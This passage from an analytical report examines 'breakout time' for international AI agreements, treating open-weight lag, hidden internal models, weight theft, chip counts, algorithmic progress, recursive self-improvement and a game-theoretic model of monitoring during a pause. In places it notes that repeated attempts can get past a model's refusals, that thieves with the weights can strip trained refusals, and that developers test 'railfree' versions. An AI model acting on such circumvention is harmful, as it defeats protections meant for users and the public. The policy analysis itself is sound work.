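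Some researchers doubt that the tests reflect real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier and success is harder to judge. It finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. Both findings could be correct if companies gain a lot from AI that still needs frequent help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

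### Superintelligence

The most ambitious proposals measure breakout time to superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An agreement could sensibly aim to prevent this, the outcome MIRI most wants to avoid, but superintelligence is almost useless as an endpoint for measuring breakout time. No test for it exists, and if MIRI is right about the danger, it would be too late to act once a system had passed one.

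The argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI) illustrates the difficulty. AGI is usually a less demanding idea, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the moment AGI arrived. Astra had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with supporting software that its rivals could not use, but 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral software. The organisation behind the test said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Two months later, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested leading models in 11 fields from chip design to law, and the best scored 12 per cent.

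If specialists cannot agree whether a model they can all try is AGI, they are unlikely to agree that a hidden one is about to become superintelligent. Negotiators would have to measure breakout time to an earlier milestone. Nuclear analysts do this by measuring the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, which is also easier to observe than the weapon itself. Using the automation of research as the milestone would gain time, because it would come before superintelligence, but it happens inside companies and is hard to measure.

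### A model whose safeguards block its use

GPT-6 Astra is also a hard case for the word "reached". OpenAI released it widely on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests, added automatic filters and reserved its advanced cyber abilities for approved users, so the model had these abilities but most people with access to it could not use them.

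A compute threshold does not reflect this distinction, because it measures only how much training took place. OpenAI's Critical threshold does not reflect it either, because it is based on what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The distinction hardly matters for automated AI research, because a developer does not need to block its own researchers. For superintelligence, the dispute is about whether any safeguards would hold.

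Ignoring the safeguards seems right for the developer and wrong for its customers:

| Who | Obstacle to using the full cyber ability | Has this party reached the end point? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own rules | Yes |
| Approved security testers | Vetting and monitoring | Yes, for as long as OpenAI allows it |
| Ordinary users | Refusals, filters and account checks | No, unless they get past all of them |
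| A thief with the weights | The trained refusals, which further training might remove, and the need for chips | Nearly |

The safeguards in the third row are less secure than they look. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into doing forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who gets past the refusals still has to get past the filters, but a patient attacker may eventually defeat a safeguard that stops most single requests.

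A developer can remove a model's safeguards quickly. OpenAI gave METR both the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, and ran some of its own tests of Astra with the safeguards set only to observe. Similarly, when North Korea's fuel rods were under seal, nobody concluded that the country had no plutonium. An agreement between states should likewise treat a party as having an ability once it controls weights that have it, even if the party currently forbids its use.

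Inspectors would then have to test a model without its safeguards. OpenAI's published results for Astra on writing attacks come from the version it gives approved security users, and the default version would probably do worse. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Astra came third overall on GDPx, but first once the testers left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields in which safety filters had interfered. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which the testers attributed to its looser filters. An inspector who saw only the public versions could easily have concluded that Google's model was the most capable in biology, when it may only have been the least restricted.

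## How far along a state or lab already is

Until June 2025, inspectors could verify how much declared uranium Iran would have if it started a breakout. In AI, the starting point is mainly the best model a party can use, what its researchers know and how many chips it has. Outsiders can observe part of each, and what they miss usually makes the real breakout time shorter than their estimate.

### Models that only the developer can use

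AI companies normally use a new model themselves before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An outsider who judged Anthropic by its public models during those weeks would have overestimated how far the company was from any cyber end point.

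Two OpenAI models show other kinds of delay. The dates for o3 come from the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Model | Interval | Length | What the developer had announced by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Announcement on 20 December 2024 to release on 16 April 2025 | 117 days | That the model existed |
| Mythos Preview | Internal availability to announcement, 2026 | At least six weeks | Nothing |
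| GPT-6 Astra | Warning on 7 August 2026 to release on 3 September | 27 days | That it might have Critical cyber abilities |

Analysts could take into account that OpenAI had a better model during both of its intervals, though the o3 it released was not necessarily identical to the one it had announced. They had no announcement to rely on for Mythos Preview. In all three cases the developer eventually disclosed its model. A party breaking an agreement would have strong reasons not to, so these intervals are weak evidence of how long it could hide one.

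Secrecy may also become more common. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Participants also mentioned pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. One expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' outputs. An inspector who tested only the products would then underestimate the company's capabilities.

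California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to report how they have used a model, including to develop other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what information developers should disclose about internally used models. Quarterly summaries are also infrequent enough that Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview could have fallen entirely between two of them.

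Charnock and colleagues would have developers report test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Developers would also report how much of the computing they use to run models goes to internal ones. A model can do much more when it runs with more computing, so its training compute alone may be a poor guide to its abilities. Companies might still avoid such rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the law does not clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", which could let a company use a system in its daily work without reporting it.

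Outside experts can assess a lab's progress much better if the developer agrees to give them direct access to its unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the organisation examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. But testing the models a company presents cannot show that it has no better one elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. They can check that a state's declaration is correct by measuring what it lists, but to check that it is complete, they have to look for things the state did not declare.

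### The public floor

Any violator can download the best open-weight model, so one with enough chips to run it starts at least that far along. This gives analysts a minimum for one part of the starting point. They can then ask how far this minimum is below the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months. It used an index that combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

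The four-month figure is low partly because the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up is lenient. The researchers resampled the test results many times and recalculated the scores. They counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they instead required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months.

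One model shows how uncertain the scores are. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just above the 150 of GPT-5 from the previous August. The uncertainty range around its score ran from 148 to 159, which includes the central score of GPT-5.5. (Comparing two models within the same resamples, as Epoch did, removes some of this uncertainty.)

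Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests could overstate the gap if testers use Chinese models hosted by outside companies and those versions perform worse than the originals.

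*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. Given five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the leading models of four months earlier. The tasks ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with over ten years' experience.

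The upper figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI's testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

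Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But its 2026 results came before any open model had matched the large jumps in cyber ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch used its own cyber index, so the higher figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

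DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, gives a better idea of the measurement error because several organisations tested it, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Tester | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests it selected and reported itself | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
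| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread between the estimates. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's. Still, the newsletter Interconnects objects that a few tests have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score.

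Interconnects also criticises the simple set-ups that CAISI and Epoch use to test coding. The models get a command line and a fixed amount of computing instead of the more elaborate tools that developers train them with. A violator would have a strong incentive to find the best tools and could spend months doing so. With different supporting software, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same puzzles.

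If public tests overstate what open models can do, a violator that starts from one will need longer to break out than analysts think, but if testers have missed some of the model's capabilities, it will need less time. Experts disagree by a factor of four about the lag of a model that anyone can download and test, and their estimates would presumably be worse for a model they had never seen.

A violator's starting point also improves without any effort on its part. Each time a developer releases a better open-weight model, anyone who was using the previous one can switch to it, and no later agreement can reliably take it away. Current open-weight models are already capable enough to be useful to attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release.

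### Theft, imitation and recruitment

Nuclear inspectors check for missing uranium by comparing the amount that should be present with the amount they measure. This method fails for model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original untouched.

Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is one terabyte. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in a little over two hours if nothing slowed or blocked it. Maintaining continuity of knowledge for weights would therefore require a complete record of every computer that had held them and everyone who could have copied them, because a single unrecorded copy would make the estimate wrong.

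AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that advanced internal models are tempting targets for foreign adversaries, though this doesn't show how likely a theft is to succeed. A successful thief would start at the victim's level, however far behind it had been. An analyst estimating the worst case therefore has to consider the best model a violator could steal, as well as the best one it could train.

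Besides chips, the thief might lack the developer's training data and software. The model's trained refusals would be a small obstacle, since, according to AISI, anyone with the weights can often remove those refusals easily.

A follower can get part of the benefit without stealing anything by using distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. This normally transfers only some of the stronger model's abilities, and it requires access to the outputs. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to withhold their largest models, partly because of the risk of distillation. Withholding a model makes it harder for rivals to catch up, but also for outsiders to know how far its developer has got. An agreement meant to provide both protection and transparency would have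 to let inspectors test such models without opening them to customers.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. The new employer may avoid months of experiments that the researcher already knows will fail, even though it gains no model weights. Outsiders can often see that a well-known scientist has moved, but they cannot measure how much time the move saved. Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme had similar trouble estimating how many months of delay the deaths of its scientists caused.

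### The same violator with three different models

Suppose an agreement forbids a capability 16 points above the best closed model on the market, measured on an index like Epoch's, and a violator gains 2 points a month. Both figures are invented, but Epoch's average gap between open and closed models for early 2026 is 8 points.

| Best model the violator has | Position relative to the best closed model on the market | Points still to gain | Breakout time |
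|---|---|---|---|
| A public open-weight model | 8 below | 24 | 12 months |
| Its own unreleased model | Level | 16 | 8 months |
| A stolen copy of a rival's unreleased model | 4 above | 12 | 6 months |

If others need eight months to detect a violation and respond, the agreement has a margin of four months in the top row and none in the middle row. In the bottom row, the violator finishes two months before they can respond. Even if inspectors knew the end point and the rate of progress exactly, they could not say whether the agreement was adequate without also knowing how far along the violator was at the start.

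The bottom row may even be optimistic, because the example assumes that the violator gains 2 points a month whichever model it has, but a better model can also speed up research. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, though progress may not speed up by as much.

Protecting weights can therefore lengthen breakout time without limiting anyone's research. Preventing the theft raises it from six months to 12 for a violator that has only the open-weight model, but adds only two months for one that already has a good model of its own.

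### Counting chips

Inspectors could use factory and sales records to work out how many AI chips exist, and owners' declarations, backed by inspections and data on power use, to work out where they are. Subtracting the number of chips located from the total would give the number unaccounted for.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, member countries would use their intelligence agencies and police to find the chips, then gather them in monitored buildings. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could help show whether they were training a new model or only running an old one, so fewer inspections would be needed.

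Some chips would probably remain unlocated, because owners resell, move and scrap them, and records contain mistakes. How much this matters depends on how much training the violator needs. The table below is based on Epoch's compute estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and again on the assumption that each chip achieves 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
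|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 22 days | 2 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 months | 15 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years | 4 months |

Failing to locate 10,000 chips would be serious if a model on the scale of DeepSeek V4 Pro were dangerous, but much less so if a dangerous model needed as much training as Grok 4. If factory records listed five million chips and inspectors located 99 per cent of them, a very good result, the missing 50,000 could still match the training of GPT-5 in about a month. In practice, a violator would need more time to gather and connect the chips, run experiments and recover from failed runs. Many of the missing chips might also belong to different owners or no longer work.

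Undeclared chips shorten breakout time by speeding up the work, while a hidden model shortens it by leaving less work to do. If progress is proportional to the number of chips, which is a simplification, a violator with a quarter more chips than it declared would finish in 80 per cent of the estimated time, or 9.6 months instead of 12. A hidden model six months ahead of the declared one would cut the same estimate to six months. To save six months with chips alone, the violator would have to hide as many chips as it had declared, which seems much harder than hiding a model file.

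When the expected breakout time is a year, inspectors should therefore worry more about unknown models than about the last few per cent of the chips. If an agreement had pushed breakout time out to ten years, the chips would matter more, because the hidden model would still save six months but a quarter more chips would save two years.

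## How fast the remaining distance can be covered

The breakout times of 12, 8 and 6 months in the last section's invented example were all for a violator that gained 2 points a month. The fourth premise of the comparison with Iran is that outsiders can estimate this rate, as they could fairly well for Iran's centrifuges. The arithmetic is even simpler for AI than for enrichment, but the inputs are far less certain.

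### The time for one training run

The nearest AI equivalent of dividing enrichment work by centrifuge capacity is to divide the arithmetic in a training run by the arithmetic the chips can do:

training time = total FLOP / (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a violator has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, so the training run takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

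| Change to the example | Training time |
|---|---|
| None | 289 days |
| 20,000 chips | 145 days |
| Utilisation of 15 per cent | 2.1 years |
| Methods three times as efficient when the run starts | 96 days |
| The dangerous model needs only 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days |
| The dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years |

These errors multiply, so an analyst who underestimates the chips by a factor of 2 and the methods by a factor of 3, and overestimates the end point by a factor of 10, will expect 289 days when the true answer is five. The end point contributes the most to the error, and nobody knows how to measure it.

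Past models are of little help in setting the end point. OpenAI used to raise its training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke the pattern, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains. If an analyst had set the end point at 100 times GPT-4's compute, GPT-5 would have come out before it was reached.

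### What the training time leaves out

The formula applies to a model trained in one long run at a steady speed. Developers now add later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning uses much less of the chips' capacity. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases its cost estimates for Chinese developers on an assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the main training and at most about 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. If a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP goes into reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, that fifth takes 231 days, as long as the other four fifths, and the total rises from 289 days to 463.

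A developer also has to find out what to train. It tests ideas at small scale, generates data, and trains models that fail or that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all spending on computing for research and development:

| Company | Period of spending | Total | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
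| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Spending is a good measure here because it roughly tracks how long a company occupies its chips, including idle hours. If a violator had to do OpenAI's proportion of other work on the same 10,000 chips, the 289 days would become more than eight years, or three and a half years with MiniMax's proportion.

A violator that already knows what works could skip much of this. For that reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject the prediction. Still, the gap between 289 days and eight years shows how much time a recruit who remembers the failed experiments might save.

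### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the decline at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Other estimates are much higher. The last column of the table below shows how long the 289-day run would take if the violator started a year later with the improved methods.

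| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Uncertainty range | Run a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 96 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 48 days |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 29 days |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 14 days |
| MIRI, highest main result | 60 times | none given | 5 days |

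The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the long first stage, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, to show how fast the compute requirement fell. The median of these lines shows the requirement falling by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives a factor of 60, which means the requirement halves every two months.

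*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and estimates how much of the rise in capability is not explained by growth in compute. Its central estimate is 6, or 9 using only the models with the best methods.

All these figures come from a small number of models whose training compute outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the source of the best guess of 10, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by an absurd factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year.

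*Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* identifies a subtler error, which is that the usual estimation methods can count differences between companies as progress over time. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the estimates are too low, and if they use the least, the estimates are too high. According to Epoch AI, the rate in a paper by the same author might be up to nine times too fast.

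Which estimate applies also depends on what the violator is trying to build. MIRI's figures describe "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, which let an early model called DistilBERT keep 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from for about 3 per cent of the compute. A violator trying to build something more capable than any existing model cannot use this shortcut, so the highest estimates are probably wrong for it, even if they are right for a developer that is catching up.

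### Whether the gains survive a limit on compute

An agreement that capped compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because some algorithmic improvements bring larger gains when more compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The trend implies a factor of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest.

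If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. A covert project with a fixed number of chips would then improve more slowly than the historical record suggests. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for 10²³ FLOP extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude.

Better data is the main rival explanation. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and artificially generated text, and they pay billions of dollars for training data and practice tasks. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter, and notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. A small covert project could keep making gains of that kind.

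Even the slowest of these estimated rates would cause trouble for inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If that rate continued, the number would fall from 10,000 to 16, the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, in just under six years. At a factor of 10 a year, it would take less than three.

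Fast progress also rewards a violator for waiting. At a factor of 10 a year, the owner of the 10,000 chips would finish soonest by working on methods for the first 95 days and only then starting the run. The run would take 159 days, so the whole attempt would last 254 days instead of 289. Inspectors who look for large training runs would have 159 days to find this one. At a factor of 3 a year, waiting doesn't pay unless the run would take longer than about 11 months. (A small secret team might not match the pace of the whole field, in which case it would gain less.)

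### AI that speeds up AI research

A better AI model can help its developer build the next model, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium does not help enrich the next kilogram. Analysts of AI breakout therefore have to ask whether a violator would speed up on the way to the end point.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating even if a developer added no staff or chips. Two forces compete. Better models do more of the research, but each further improvement is harder to find than the one before. Acceleration sustains itself if

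return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth about 15 points, or 6.5 in the units of the formula. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

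Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. If the help from AI rose from nothing to that level over the 16 points, each point added 9 per cent, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of 4 is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found a factor of 1.4 to 2, which by the same calculation is only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

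The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests, because it depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises by a factor of 10 a year instead of 3, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below 9. But research effort may also have grown faster than the assumed factor of 3, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The effect of each point is probably rising as well, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones.

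The threshold makes a large difference to breakout time. The violator in the last section had 16 points to gain and started at 2 points a month. Suppose its staff and chips stay fixed, and that doubling its research effort would double its pace at any given stage. If each point gained adds 9 per cent to its effort, difficulty grows faster than effort and the attempt takes about 14 months. At 15 per cent the two roughly cancel and it takes eight months. At 25 per cent it takes about five.

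Acceleration might also come in spurts. If AI can improve only the part of training that accounts for half the cost, it can at most halve the total. Experiments could be another bottleneck, since new methods still have to be tried on real chips. Researchers have tried to estimate how far extra labour can replace experiments, but have not yet found a clear answer.

Measurements of the present pace are open to disagreement. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, but that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with Anthropic's finding. Neither result shows whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a developer could pass the point where it does before any acceleration becomes visible, and that progress can also be fast without reaching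 that point. In the paper's model, companies that share improvements can sustain acceleration together even when none could do so alone. A covert project cut off from other developers' results might therefore progress more slowly than the industry it left.

### A follower catching up with a paused leader

All these calculations need an end point. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the leading country's level in place of the unknown danger level. Its model calculates the catch-up time, or how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped advancing. Gan designed the model to test agreements such as Plan A, a proposal for a long pause by the United States and China.

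In the model the follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed *a*, and it picks up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is

a + δG

When the leader stops, the gap starts to close. Diffusion slows as it does, because there is less left to copy, until almost all further progress has to come from the follower's own research. If *a* stays constant and the gap starts at G₀, the follower draws level after

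T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own work at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. With δ at 0.132 a month, the catch-up time is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or 12 months.

That follower is only six months behind, meaning it is where the leader was six months ago. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for twice the length of its lead. For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, the formula would give six months.

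However, Gan took both the 12 months and the six-month lead as inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. With the same 12 months, an eight-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 58 per cent of the follower's progress, and a four-month lead would imply 94 per cent. Nobody has measured this share directly.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

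Suppose both countries now pause and keep their word. The gap between their models stays the same, but they go on installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, close to the recent worldwide trend of seven months. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so each year of the pause doubles how fast a country could do research if it broke the agreement.

A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up sooner. The full model also accounts for research speeding up as AI models improve, which the simple formula leaves out.

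| Month of the pause when the follower starts cheating | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The time falls by less than half in the first year because the extra chips speed up only the follower's own research. Diffusion still closes the same fraction of the gap each month.

An observer watching the models would expect the opposite. After two years the leader is exactly as far ahead as on the first day, but has less than half as long to react. A standard that was adequate at the start can therefore fail later. If inspectors need ten months to detect cheating, they would succeed with two months to spare at the start of the pause, but a year into it the follower would overtake the leader before they noticed.

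Gan assumes that compute grows during the pause but knowledge does not. If published research kept reducing the compute needed for training, as the estimates above suggest it might, the catch-up time would fall faster. An agreement that also limited chip production would slow the fall.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

A shorter catch-up time demands better monitoring, which costs money and effort. Gan asks when two countries would both choose to pay for it. Each either pauses or secretly advances, and Gan assigns a value to every outcome:

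| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These are a country's payoffs before it pays for monitoring. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating while the other pauses. The payoffs reflect assumptions about survival, control over the future, development costs and the risk of catastrophe, which Gan sets at 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control.

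If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the rival resumes development and both end up in the race, which is worth 1.0. Cheating successfully is worth 0.7 more than cooperating honestly (3.2 − 2.5) and 2.2 more than being caught (3.2 − 1.0). Cheating therefore stops being attractive when the chance of being caught is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 per cent.

Monitoring in the model produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 per cent, mw has to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher rate. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race (2.5 − 1.0), and will pay no more than that. Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, so m cannot exceed 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Both requirements together give the monitoring condition:

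0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 0.056

Monitoring strong enough to deter the follower can be worthwhile only if the window is at least 6.9 months. If a country can resume work immediately after a finding, the window equals the catch-up time, which falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the burden of such monitoring would outweigh the benefits of cooperation.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because a follower that cheated anyway at the minimum level of monitoring would still have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would require 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would accept, so the agreement in the example could not begin. The game also assumes that every finding is true and public, although real inspectors raise false alarms and governments argue about the evidence.

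### What moves the limit

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

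If the leader needs two months to prepare before resuming development, the limit comes eight months earlier. Cheaper monitoring helps most, and halving its cost makes the agreement last almost until the end of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the leader is due to restart.

Joint safety research, by contrast, makes a pause less dangerous but leaves the catch-up time unchanged. Because the pause is safer, both countries value cooperation more and will give up more to protect it. Gan got 25.5 months by reducing the assumed risk during a joint pause from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent.

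Governments could also slow the follower down. Halving diffusion, for example by protecting research secrets, raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower's own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level, which greatly helps the leader. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research, but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could not start at the baseline cost, but it could at half that cost, because the shortest workable window would fall to about 3.4 months.

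When the rivals also have equally good models, any secret progress puts the cheat in front at once, and catch-up time is zero. Gan then has to ask how large a lead would be decisive. The answer determines how long the agreement can last:

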